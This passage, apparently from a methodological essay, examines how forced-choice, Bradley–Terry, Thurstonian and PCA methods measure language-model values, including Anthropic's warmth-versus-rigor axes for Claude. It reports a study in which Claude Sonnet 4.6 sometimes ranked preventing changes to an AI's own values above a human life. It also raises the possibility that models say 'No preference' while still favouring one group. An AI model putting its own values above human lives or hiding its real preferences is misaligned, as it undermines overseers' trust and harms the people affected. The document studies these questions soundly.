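This average correlation equals −1 for two values and about −0.11 for ten, whatever the respondents are like, even for models that answer at random. Counts of choices between warmth and rigor will therefore be perfectly negatively correlated, whether or not the two values are opposed. With ten values, some pairs can still correlate positively, but others must then correlate more negatively to offset them. Inglehart considered this effect minor in his rankings of twelve goals.

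The fixed total also constrains how the scores relate to other variables. Because the total is constant, its covariance with any other variable is zero, so the individual scores' covariances with that variable must add up to zero. If models with more warmth points have more satisfied users, then models with more points for some other value must have less satisfied users, even if users like every value on the list. With only two values, the correlations are equal in size and opposite in sign. Comparing consequences helped to separate Bem's masculinity and femininity scales, but it can't separate two values scored this way.

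### From choices to utilities

Most studies of language models fit a statistical model to the choices instead of counting them. The Bradley–Terry model gives every option a number, its utility, and assumes that the probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Suppose a model chooses warmth over rigor 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so the utilities differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If it also chooses rigor over efficiency 75% of the time, those utilities differ by 1.1 too. The utilities of warmth and efficiency should then differ by about 2.2, so the model should choose warmth over efficiency at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Fitting all the pairs at once finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

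The 90% is a prediction that could be wrong. If the model picks warmth over efficiency only 60% of the time, no single set of utilities fits its choices. A good fit is therefore evidence that the model has a consistent order of priority, which simple counting does not test.

Thurstonian models, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, reach a similar result by a different route. They treat an option's utility as something that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The respondent picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities fluctuate independently, their difference is also normal, and

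P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, then z is about 0.71 and the respondent picks x about 76% of the time.

Both formulas contain only differences between utilities. Adding 5 to every utility does not change any of the probabilities, so even unlimited choices cannot show whether a model's utilities are all high or all low. The fitted gap between warmth and rigor would be zero for both models A and B.

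The unit of measurement is also arbitrary, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the probabilities unchanged. A near-certain choice may therefore reflect a large difference or a small one with very little noise. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may order tea every morning. Consistent choices show which option the respondent prefers, but they are weak evidence that the preference is strong.

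### Adding a zero point

One solution is to include an option that can serve as zero. In a study of how models rank outcomes such as receiving money or averting a death, Trhlik and colleagues included "no change" among the outcomes and fixed its utility at 0. A positive utility then means that the model prefers that outcome to the status quo. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study by Ren and colleagues that also located an absolute zero point, which let them separate positive from negative utilities.

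For warmth and rigor, the zero point could be a plain reply that expresses neither. If model A prefers a warm reply to the plain one 95% of the time, and a rigorous reply to the plain one equally often, its Bradley–Terry utilities for warmth and rigor are both about 2.9. Model B, which chooses at random in both comparisons, gets 0 for each. Every question is still a forced choice, but the results distinguish a model that favors both values from one that favors neither.

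This works only if the plain reply is a fair baseline. A reply without warmth or rigor will probably also be shorter and less useful, and a model may reject it for those reasons. Setting the plain reply to zero for every model also assumes that it is equally attractive to all of them, which we can't confirm from the choices.

### Recovering levels from statements

Thurstonian item response theory tries to recover levels without a zero option. Item response theory is a family of models that explain answers by a respondent's traits and the properties of each question. *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026) describes the Thurstonian version as one that makes the utility of each option depend on both. In the simplest case, a statement's utility for a respondent is

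utility = aθ

where θ is the respondent's level of the trait and a measures how strongly the statement reflects it. For a reverse-keyed statement, a is negative.

Consider two pairs of statements about warmth (θw) and rigor (θr), all with the same strength a:

- "I comfort people" against "I check every step": aθw − aθr = a(θw − θr)
- "I comfort people" against "I skip steps": aθw − (−aθr) = a(θw + θr)

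The response to the first pair depends on the difference between the two traits, as on any bipolar scale. The response to the second depends on their sum, because preferring "I comfort people" to "I skip steps" indicates warmth, rigor or both. The sum and difference together determine the level of each trait, as shown in the first section. Statements of unequal strength also provide some information about the sum, because 2θw − θr depends on both the sum and the difference.

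In the second pair, only one statement is flattering. A model that favors flattering statements about itself will choose "I comfort people" whether or not it does. Evaluators can prevent this by matching the statements for attractiveness. But they will then find few pairs that combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one, which is the kind of pair that recovers levels.

If the pairs give information only about differences, the software will still print a score for each trait, because it also uses a prior, an assumption about how traits are distributed before any answers are collected. With independent priors centred on zero and equally wide, the best estimate from a difference d alone is +d/2 for warmth and −d/2 for rigor. Models A and B would both get (0, 0), and every other respondent would get exactly opposite scores on the two traits. Scores for individual traits therefore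 don't prove that the choices contained information about levels.

### An experiment with known answers

Okada and colleagues tested this approach on personality traits. They started with 98 statements about the Big Five and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each one is, from 1 to 9. As a check, the two models also rated 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and each model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ones.

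An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements. The two statements in each pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable, with ratings that differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. The selection rules also required 40–60% of the pairs to combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one.

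Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented people, whose Big Five levels the researchers had set in advance. The models rated the 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in the 30 pairs, both on seven-point scales. They did both tasks twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Okada and colleagues then fitted one statistical model per format to the answers of all nine models under both instructions, so that all scores within a format were on the same scale.

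With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress produced a significant shift in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The pairs recovered the personas' true traits less accurately, but the correlations between estimated and true levels were mostly 0.50 or above. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from having 30 answers to analyse instead of 60.

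The comparisons weren't strictly forced, because the middle of the scale was "About the same". A model could have avoided any shift by choosing that option every time, but then no one could have recovered the personas from its answers.

Of the 30 pairs, 12 mix forward and reverse keys, the minimum allowed, and all 12 contain a statement about neuroticism. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits on which a low score is desirable. If we reverse its scoring and call it emotional stability, no mixed pairs remain. Every pair then compares two desirable traits, using either two statements that indicate more of them or two that indicate less.

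The pairs therefore mostly capture differences between desirable traits. Raising all five traits by the same amount would hardly change the choices, except where paired statements differ in strength. The instruction to impress raised all five in the ratings, so part of the improvement must come from using a format that barely registers such a rise, whether the rise is flattery or a real difference between personas.

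The recovery of the personas also does not show that the format measured overall levels. The researchers gave the personas realistic correlations between traits, averaging about 0.31 once neuroticism is reversed. With those correlations, a test that perfectly measured each trait relative to the persona's own average, but did not measure the average itself, would still correlate at about 0.74 with the true levels. A more direct test would compare personas that are high on every trait with personas that are low on every trait, as the comparison between models A and B does for warmth and rigor.

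The experiment is still good evidence that matched pairs can show which traits stand out in a model's profile, but much weaker evidence that they can show how high the model scores overall.

### How researchers rank what models prefer

The best-known use of forced choice on language models is *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study of 23 models by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair they tested, they asked which outcome the model would prefer and accepted only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, showed the outcomes in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers.

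Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest models produced cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predicted its other choices better for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

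These results are good evidence of a stable order among the outcomes. They don't show that the models value any outcome highly, since adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the formula's output.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got such figures by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

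U(N) = a ln N + b

One Japanese life is worth N American lives when the two utilities are equal. Since ln 1 = 0, this gives

N = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US)

An added constant cancels out here, so the exchange rate doesn't need a zero point. But it depends heavily on a, which measures how much the model responds to the number of lives. If a is 0.1 and the b values differ by 0.23, the formula gives an exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life, the kind of result reported. With variances of 1, however, that model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56% of the time. A lopsided exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak preference in a model that responds little to the number of lives.

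Some models always answered "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference. Averaging over both orders of the options turns these answers into a 50–50 result, which made the fitted utilities more accurate. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. This is plausible, but a simple position bias would also show up most clearly when the options are close.

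The *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, launched in 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, which also produced *Utility Engineering*, applies a similar method to prominent people, companies and countries. It covers models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. A typical question is "Which of these two people do you trust more to do the right thing?" The model gives a brief reason and then a choice, and is asked again with the two options swapped. A Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of being chosen.

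Such a ranking only compares people with each other, so it cannot show whether the model would rate any of them as trustworthy on their own. The dashboard also drops refusals before calculating the ratings, which is reasonable if refusals are rare. But a model that declined most comparisons would still get a full ranking based on the few it answered.

Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, used Bradley–Terry to rank values, based on the requests and scores from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' study of conflicting values. The analysis treated each request as a contest between two values and ranked all 3,302 values separately for each model. The rankings predicted the winners of contests held back from the fitting with 62.4% accuracy for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models evidently have a much clearer order of priority than others.

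A value can win a contest even when the reply goes against it. In one contest, a user asks how investigators recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses to give technical details. The judge scored the reply 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so legal justice won. But 3 is neutral on that scale, so the judge thought the reply went slightly against legal justice. This information is in the original scores but is lost in the ranking.

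### The same choice in another setting

A ranking is more useful if it holds outside the test. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, reworded them or relabelled the options. Trhlik and colleagues made a more substantial change by having the model choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, as well as with no task.

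They tested five models on 50 outcomes and collected 122,500 choices from each. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. That figure is high partly because the list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and almost any set of priorities would rank those two far apart. Closer comparisons were less stable. On average, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, with some of the largest changes in outcomes about human lives and animals.

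For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's own values outranked preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, for two when it was a vlog script, and for none in the other three settings. Depending on the setting, someone who tested only one could report that the model puts its own values above human life or that it never does.

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the ratio between two utilities varied across settings. For a typical pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Unlike the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, these ratios depend on the choice of zero, and they become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. That may explain some of the extreme cases, in which ratios changed more than thirtyfold. But the typical ratio still changed about twofold when the denominator was the utility of receiving $1 million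 or $100 million, which models should place well above "no change".

The models' own priorities may not have changed. A vlog script is written in the user's voice, so a model may have chosen what it expected the user to say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. The distinction may not matter to someone deploying the model, because the choice changes either way.

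Another way to test a ranking is to see whether it affects a model's work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examined whether models produce better work when it serves an outcome they rank highly, and found no overall effect in 8,400 blind comparisons. The average utility gap between the outcomes compared was 2.18, large enough to make an effect plausible. Fewer than half of the comparisons had a winner, so the test may have missed a small effect. Still, forced choices that fit a utility function well don't necessarily predict a model's effort.

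### Letting the model say it has no preference

A forced choice can't distinguish a preference from a tie that the model had to break. One test is to add a neutral option. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o's preferences between the lives of people in 11 countries, using a four-point scale that required the model to favour one country and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

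On the four-point scale, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others, much as in *Utility Engineering*. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

The 100% has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may value the lives equally and rely on weak associations when it has to choose. Or it may have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to such questions, while still favouring some countries in its decisions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce the same responses.

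Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, offer the best evidence for the second reading. They tested ten models on questions about gender, race and religion that didn't contain enough information for a correct answer. In one version, they asked the model whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and in another, they asked it to choose between Mary and James. They then subtracted the rate of answers favouring one group from the rate favouring the other, so 0 means equal treatment and 1 means the model always favours the same group.

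When models judged people separately, the gap between men and women was rarely above 0.1 on three of the five benchmarks. The gaps were much larger when models chose between people directly. On a benchmark about who should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 0.77, compared with roughly 0 when it judged each person alone. These results are compatible because a model may answer yes for everyone and still use gender to break ties, just as it may value both warmth and rigor and put one first.

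A large gap between how often a model picks each value can come from a slight preference, because a model with little noise in its answers will make the same choice nearly every time. Asking models to reason step by step made their choices more lopsided and more consistent across different wordings, which shows that the preference is systematic but not that it is strong.

Marcuzzi and colleagues then added the option "Prefer not to answer". They report that the remaining answers changed little and were usually still skewed. On a benchmark about who is more likely to have written a toxic statement, the model OSS-120B declined to answer 48% of the time, but when it did answer, it nearly always picked the same sex. The models had no relevant information for choosing between men and women, so they had no good reason to prefer either. If they did have a preference, and declined only when they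 had none, we might expect the remaining answers to be skewed.

The results differ between benchmarks, however. On BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes, models declined at least 80% of the time, and the gap among the remaining answers shrank for nine of the ten models. For one model it fell from 34 percentage points to 5. On StereoSet the gaps barely changed, but most models declined less than 5% of the time, so the neutral option could have had little effect. The toxicity benchmark is therefore better evidence than StereoSet that a skew can persist even when models often choose the neutral option.

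*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models pairs of values from a list of 16, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and asked directly which took priority. The models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Forced choice would have recorded a preference in all of those cases.

They then compared the models' stated rankings with the values they favoured in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both parts of the test forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. That ranking excluded neutral answers, so it contained only preferences the model stated when it could have been neutral.

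Many forced answers about abstract values seem to be noise, since removing them improved the ranking so much. But the forced choices in the dilemmas can't be mostly noise, or they wouldn't agree so well with the preferences that appeared unprompted in the model's responses.

When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They attribute this to how often models chose to stay neutral, which left few choices to build a ranking from. The drop doesn't show that the earlier agreement was not real.

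A neutral option introduces its own bias if a model uses it to avoid difficult questions. Evaluators can check for this by including cases where they know the right answer. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), for example, the prompt describes a user who prefers stable options to variable ones but is indifferent between vivid and muted colours. A model that follows the description should be neutral about colour but not about stability.

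### When the decision itself forces a choice

Defenders of forced choice can reply that deployed models don't always have a neutral option. A school with one vacancy can hire Mary or James but not both. If its software accepts only a name, a model that would have answered "No preference" in a survey will still name someone. The tiebreaker then matters a great deal to the applicants, and an evaluation that lets the model stay neutral will miss it. For this reason, Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend forced comparisons as a stress test. They also advise developers to avoid such comparisons in deployed systems, for example by having the model assess each applicant separately.

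This is a strong defence for decisions that really have two outcomes. It also explains why even a slight preference can be worth measuring. A hiring system that breaks every tie in favour of the same group will discriminate against the other on a large scale, even if its preference is weak by any other measure.

The defence is weaker when the test removes options that the real situation offers. A model advising on a hire can often ask for more information, recommend a second interview or say that the candidates are equally good. The results from Trhlik and colleagues add the condition that the test should resemble the task the model will perform. A bare question answered with A or B is reasonably close to how some automated systems use a model, but it is unlike most conversations.

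A forced choice between warmth and rigor may correctly measure which one a model favors when it must choose, but it seldom has to, because one reply can usually express both.

Evaluators can often get both kinds of information by asking in two steps. The model first answers with a neutral option available. If it chooses that option, the evaluator asks again and requires a preference. Reporting the two sets of answers separately would distinguish the priorities a model expresses freely from those it expresses only when required to choose. If warmth and rigor tie, comparing each with a plain reply would show whether the model favors both or is indifferent to both.

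## Value axes extracted from conversations by statistics

Rating scales and forced choices require researchers to decide beforehand which values to compare. Researchers can instead use statistics to identify possible comparisons, by finding which values tend to appear together in a model's replies. Anthropic did this for Claude in July 2026, and the warmth-to-rigor axis in the first section comes from that study.

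### How Anthropic built its four axes

Anthropic started with the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in earlier conversations. Its researchers grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. They then sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026.

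Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. Anthropic also had Claude identify the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, and controlled for all three. A common way to do this is to predict each label from the controls and analyse only the variation that they don't explain. Without these controls, an axis might reflect differences in task or topic, such as those between condolence letters and tax questions, rather than differences in values.

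The last step was dimensionality reduction, which compresses many variables into a few. It produced four axes:

- **Deference vs. Caution** runs from accommodation and respect for preferences to responsible guidance and harm reduction.
- **Warmth vs. Rigor** runs from positive framing and encouragement to accuracy and transparency.
- **Depth vs. Brevity** runs from nuance and critical thinking to brevity and compliance.
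- **Candor vs. Execution** runs from honesty and transparency to results orientation and optimization.

A few values dominate each axis. Roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 contribute less than the average value does.

Unlike in a forced choice, the labeller could mark both warmth and rigor in one conversation, and Anthropic points out that the two sides of an axis are not mutually exclusive. The labels are 339 separate, very coarse scales, and only the last step turns them into axes. After that step, a conversation with many values from both sides of an axis can have the same position on it as a conversation with none, just as models A and B did in the first section.

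Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation, which The Decoder specifies as the variation left after the controls. If the 339 labels were unrelated and all counted equally, four axes would capture only about 1.2% (4/339). These percentages aren't comparable between studies with different numbers of variables. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), two components captured 72.5%, but the analysis used only ten value directions inside a language model, which it arranged in a rough circle.

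### Differences between the models

Anthropic averaged each model's positions over all its conversations and expressed the result in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 0.14 toward deference | 0.09 toward deference | 0.24 toward caution |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 0.17 toward warmth | 0.10 toward rigor | about 0.07 toward rigor |
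| Depth vs. Brevity | 0.14 toward brevity | 0.08 toward brevity | 0.23 toward depth |

The 0.07 is inferred from the fact that the three models contributed equal numbers of conversations, so their averages should sum to zero. It fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7 leans most toward rigor, since by these figures Opus 4.6 does. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans toward candor and Opus 4.6 toward execution.

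Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation between conversations. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation is warmer than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 58% of the time. For the largest gap in the table, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Deference vs. Caution, the equivalent figure is 61%. The differences are still unlikely to be due to chance, because an average over 100,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.003.

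Which model wrote a reply therefore explains about 3% of the variation on Deference vs. Caution and 1.5% on Warmth vs. Rigor. Nearly all the variation is between conversations with the same model, and the axes mostly describe that variation. A different axis, or two separate scales, might describe the differences between models better, but three models are too few to find out.

Claude's responses differed most between languages on Warmth vs. Rigor and Candor vs. Execution. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. A position on the Warmth vs. Rigor axis can't show whether the Hindi reply left out the criticism or gave the same criticism with more encouragement.

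### Why principal components come out as contrasts

In its report, Anthropic describes its method only as "dimensionality reduction". The most common method of this kind is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces correlated variables with a few uncorrelated weighted sums. The first sum captures as much of the variation as possible, and each later sum captures as much as possible of what remains. PCA can produce an axis from warmth to rigor even when warm replies tend to be more rigorous than others.

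Suppose judges score many replies on warmth, encouragement, rigor and accuracy, and rescale each score to have a variance of 1. Warmth and encouragement correlate at 0.6, and so do rigor and accuracy. All four correlations across the two pairs are 0.2. These are the principal components:

| Component | Weighted sum | Eigenvalue | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (warmth + encouragement + rigor + accuracy) / 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
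| 2 | (warmth + encouragement − rigor − accuracy) / 2 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 3 | (warmth − encouragement) / √2 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 4 | (rigor − accuracy) / √2 | 0.4 | 10% |

An eigenvalue is the variance of a component. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances, so for the first two components

variance 1 = [4 + 2(0.6 + 0.6 + 4 × 0.2)] / 4 = 2.0

variance 2 = [4 + 2(0.6 + 0.6 − 4 × 0.2)] / 4 = 1.2

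Every correlation in the data is positive, so warm replies tend to be slightly more rigorous than average, even though a researcher would probably name the second component "warmth versus rigor".

The minus signs appear because the components must be uncorrelated with each other. When all the correlations are positive, the first component gives every value a positive weight and measures how strongly a reply expresses all the values together. Each later component must give some values negative weights to be uncorrelated with the first. The first component is the sum, and the second is the difference score from the first section.

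The order of the components does depend on the sign of the correlations. If the correlations across the pairs were −0.2 instead of +0.2, the same two components would appear with their eigenvalues swapped, so "warmth versus rigor" would come first. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs either the correlations or the complete list of components, including any that measures the overall level.

Subtracting the average score before the analysis makes a contrast look even more like an opposition. Both Zhang, Xiao and colleagues and Han and colleagues subtracted each model's average from its scores. In this example, subtracting each reply's average changes the correlation between warmth and rigor from +0.2 to −0.6.

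### Whether Claude's values are opposed

The example shows what PCA can do, not what happened in the Claude data. None of Anthropic's four axes measures how many values Claude expresses overall. The first component would have measured this if nearly all the labels correlated positively and the analysis kept the differences in that total. So either many labels correlated negatively or some step removed much of the variation in the total. The controls may have removed some of it, because users who express many values probably get replies that do too.

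Anthropic gives two descriptions of how the sides of an axis relate. One is that "warm" responses are often also "encouraging" but less often "rigorous". This would also be true in the four-value example. Suppose 60% of warm responses are encouraging and 40% are rigorous, while 30% of all responses are rigorous. Warm responses are then less often rigorous than encouraging, but more often rigorous than responses in general.

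In the other description, the two sides of an axis do oppose each other. Anthropic writes that conversations with more values from one side usually have fewer from the other. The Decoder reports this trade-off only for the first two axes, and adds that a single conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

The first two axes can't differ from the other two only in whether values from both sides can appear in the same conversation, since Anthropic says warmth and rigor can. Most likely, Anthropic checked how often values from the two sides occurred together and found a negative association only for the first two axes. Neither account describes the test, gives the size of the association or indicates whether Anthropic calculated it before or after the controls. The study therefore provides some evidence that warmth trades off against rigor, and deference against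 caution. For the other two axes, a higher score on one side doesn't imply less of the other.

This is unsurprising given the labels on the third axis. Its brevity end also includes compliance, accommodation and respect for preferences, and its depth end includes user empowerment. The axis seems to contrast doing what the user asked with explaining things, and a short reply can do both.

Even the negative associations do not necessarily mean that warmth and rigor compete within a reply. Anthropic controlled for task, topic and user values but left differences between languages in the data, and then compared languages on the resulting axes. If Claude is warmer and less rigorous in Hindi than in Russian, pooling the two makes the correlation more negative. The sample gave each of the 20 languages equal weight, which makes any such effect larger than it would be in everyday use. The controls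 also miss differences within each category. Two requests for career advice may count as the same task even though one user is distressed and the other wants a salary table.

The labeller, Sonnet 4.6, could also have contributed. If it treats warmth and rigor as alternatives, it may overlook the rigor in a warm reply. Anthropic reviewed labels manually and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translations can show whether language affects the labels, but not whether one label affects another, because the labeller could have the same habit in every language.

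Anthropic argues that the axes track something real because they match how people perceive the models. Sonnet 4.6 has a reputation for warmth, and users have noticed that Opus 4.7 hedges more. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check, since the profiles largely match Anthropic's own descriptions. Even an independent match would support the value labels more than the choice to put warmth and rigor at opposite ends of one axis, because separate scores for each would presumably match those impressions too.

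The four axes are still useful for monitoring. They reduce 339 labels to four numbers that can show a change between versions, and a difference score cancels a labeller's tendency to find more of everything in long replies. Anthropic could keep these advantages and remove most of the ambiguity by also reporting how many conversations show values from only one side, only the other, both or neither. A model that shows both in 60% of conversations and neither in 20% could have the same average position as one that shows both in 10% and neither in 70%.

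### Burt's contrasts and Thurstone's rotation

Psychologists argued over the same kind of contrast in intelligence testing in the 1930s and 1940s. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, so nearly all the correlations are positive, as in the four-value example. The dispute was about factor analysis, which differs from PCA in treating the scores as effects of a few underlying factors:

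score = loading × factor + a part specific to that test

With several factors, each has its own loading. A loading says how strongly the score reflects the factor.

The British psychologist Cyril Burt extracted a general factor first and then "bipolar" factors, such as one with verbal tests at one end and practical tests at the other. L. L. Thurstone considered negative loadings implausible for abilities, because being good with words should not lower anyone's score on a spatial puzzle. He therefore rotated the factors, drawing new axes through the same space until each test loaded on as few of them as possible. He called this "simple structure".

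The four values show what was at stake. Here are Burt's solution, a rotated solution with uncorrelated factors, and one that allows the factors to correlate:

| | Burt: general | Burt: bipolar | Uncorrelated: factor 1 | Uncorrelated: factor 2 | Correlated: factor 1 | Correlated: factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0 |
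| Rigor | 0.63 | −0.45 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.63 | −0.45 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.77 |

All three reproduce the correlations exactly, apart from rounding. In Burt's version, the correlation between warmth and rigor is 0.63 × 0.63 − 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2. In the last version, two values on the same factor correlate at 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.6, and two values on different factors at 0.6 times the correlation between the factors. That correlation must therefore be

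0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33

The last version is the easiest to interpret. It has a warmth factor and a rigor factor, and replies with more of one tend to have somewhat more of the other. It fits these data as well as Burt's version does, so no calculation on them can show which is truer.

Burt had a good reply to Thurstone. He argued that factors are ways of classifying scores and need not be abilities inside anyone's head. On this reading, the bipolar factor means only that some people do better on verbal tests than their general level would suggest. Burt also kept the general factor, which separated people who excelled at everything from people who failed everything. A profile of value axes without an overall level leaves out this part of his description.

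Thurstone later accepted correlated factors, and the general factor then returned as an explanation for their correlations. This resolved much of the disagreement about the data, but psychologists kept arguing about what the general factor is.

Real opposites remain opposites after rotation. If the correlations across the pairs were −0.6, the factor correlation would be −0.6 / 0.6 = −1, and warmth and rigor would be opposite ends of a single factor however the researcher drew the axes. The factor correlation is therefore a much better test of a bipolar scale than the signs of the loadings, provided the researcher uses a rotation that, unlike varimax, lets the factors correlate.

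### How many axes to keep

A researcher also has to decide how many factors or components to keep. One traditional rule keeps those with eigenvalues above 1, because each captures more variation than a single variable. This rule keeps two in the four-value example. Another method is to plot the eigenvalues in order and stop where the curve levels off. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps only components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size.

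These rules would do little to limit Claude's axes to four. In random data with 339 variables and 309,815 cases, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.07. If all the labels count equally, Anthropic's four axes have an average eigenvalue of about 12.7 (15% of 339, divided by four), and many smaller components would probably also exceed 1.07. The choice of four does not show how many dimensions Claude's values have. It is a sensible number for a reader to take in, and Anthropic's stated aim was to make thousands of values tractable.

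The number of components a researcher keeps affects which values look opposed. In the four-value example, a researcher who discards the overall level and keeps one component gets a "warmth versus rigor" axis that can't distinguish a reply with both from a reply with neither. With 339 labels, the information needed to tell them apart could easily lie in a fifth or tenth component.

### Correlations between yes/no labels

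Labels that are only present or absent limit how strongly two values can correlate. The first section's example was honesty and deception, which had a correlation of just −0.11 when each appeared in 10% of replies and they never appeared together. Positive correlations have limits too. If encouragement appears in 10% of replies, warmth appears in 50%, and every encouraging reply is also warm, the correlation is only

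√(0.1 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5)) = 0.33

Labels of similar frequency can correlate more strongly than labels whose frequencies differ, so an analysis may group values partly by how common they are. Psychologists call such a grouping a difficulty factor, because the same problem occurs in tests that mix easy and hard questions.

The limit on negative correlations matters more here. Two rare values that occur together can have a correlation as high as +1, but if they never occur together, the correlation stays close to zero. Ordinary correlations therefore understate opposition between rare values. This slightly supports Anthropic's first two axes, where the association was negative despite this limit.

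The usual remedy is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each label marks the upper part of a continuous, normally distributed quality, and it estimates the correlation between the two qualities. An ordinary correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.5 for labels that each appear in half of the replies, and 1 for encouragement and warmth in the example above.

The ordinary correlation between honesty and deception is −0.11, which nearly hides their opposition. The tetrachoric correlation is −1, which shows the opposition clearly but depends on a strong assumption. It puts every reply on one line, with the honest 10% at one end, the deceptive 10% at the other and the remaining 80% in between. Replies that are neither honest nor deceptive, such as the limerick and the table of contents, are therefore counted as moderately honest.

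Rare labels cause problems for either method. If two unrelated values each appear in 0.1% of the 309,815 Claude conversations, they should occur together by chance in about 0.3 conversations. Finding no such conversation would be almost no evidence about whether the values conflict, yet a tetrachoric estimate could treat it as perfect opposition. Merging the 3,307 values into 339 reduces this problem but requires deciding by hand which values belong together.

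### When one line looks like two dimensions

Factor analysis can also make the opposite mistake of splitting a real bipolar line into two dimensions. It assumes that someone farther along a line is always more likely to endorse an item at that end. But people often endorse only the items near their own position. A moderate may agree with "raise taxes a little" but reject both "abolish all taxes" and "nationalise every company", while someone farther left may reject the small tax rise as too timid. Wijbrandt van Schuur and Henk Kiers showed in 1994 that factor analysis adds a spurious factor when people respond this way.

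For example, suppose replies really do lie on a single line from warmth to rigor, with tact in the middle. A third of the replies are near each value, and each reply shows only the nearest one. No two values ever appear together, so every pair correlates at −0.5.

A single factor can't produce this pattern. With one factor, the correlation between two values is the product of their loadings, so multiplying the three correlations gives

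(λ₁λ₂) × (λ₁λ₃) × (λ₂λ₃) = (λ₁λ₂λ₃)²

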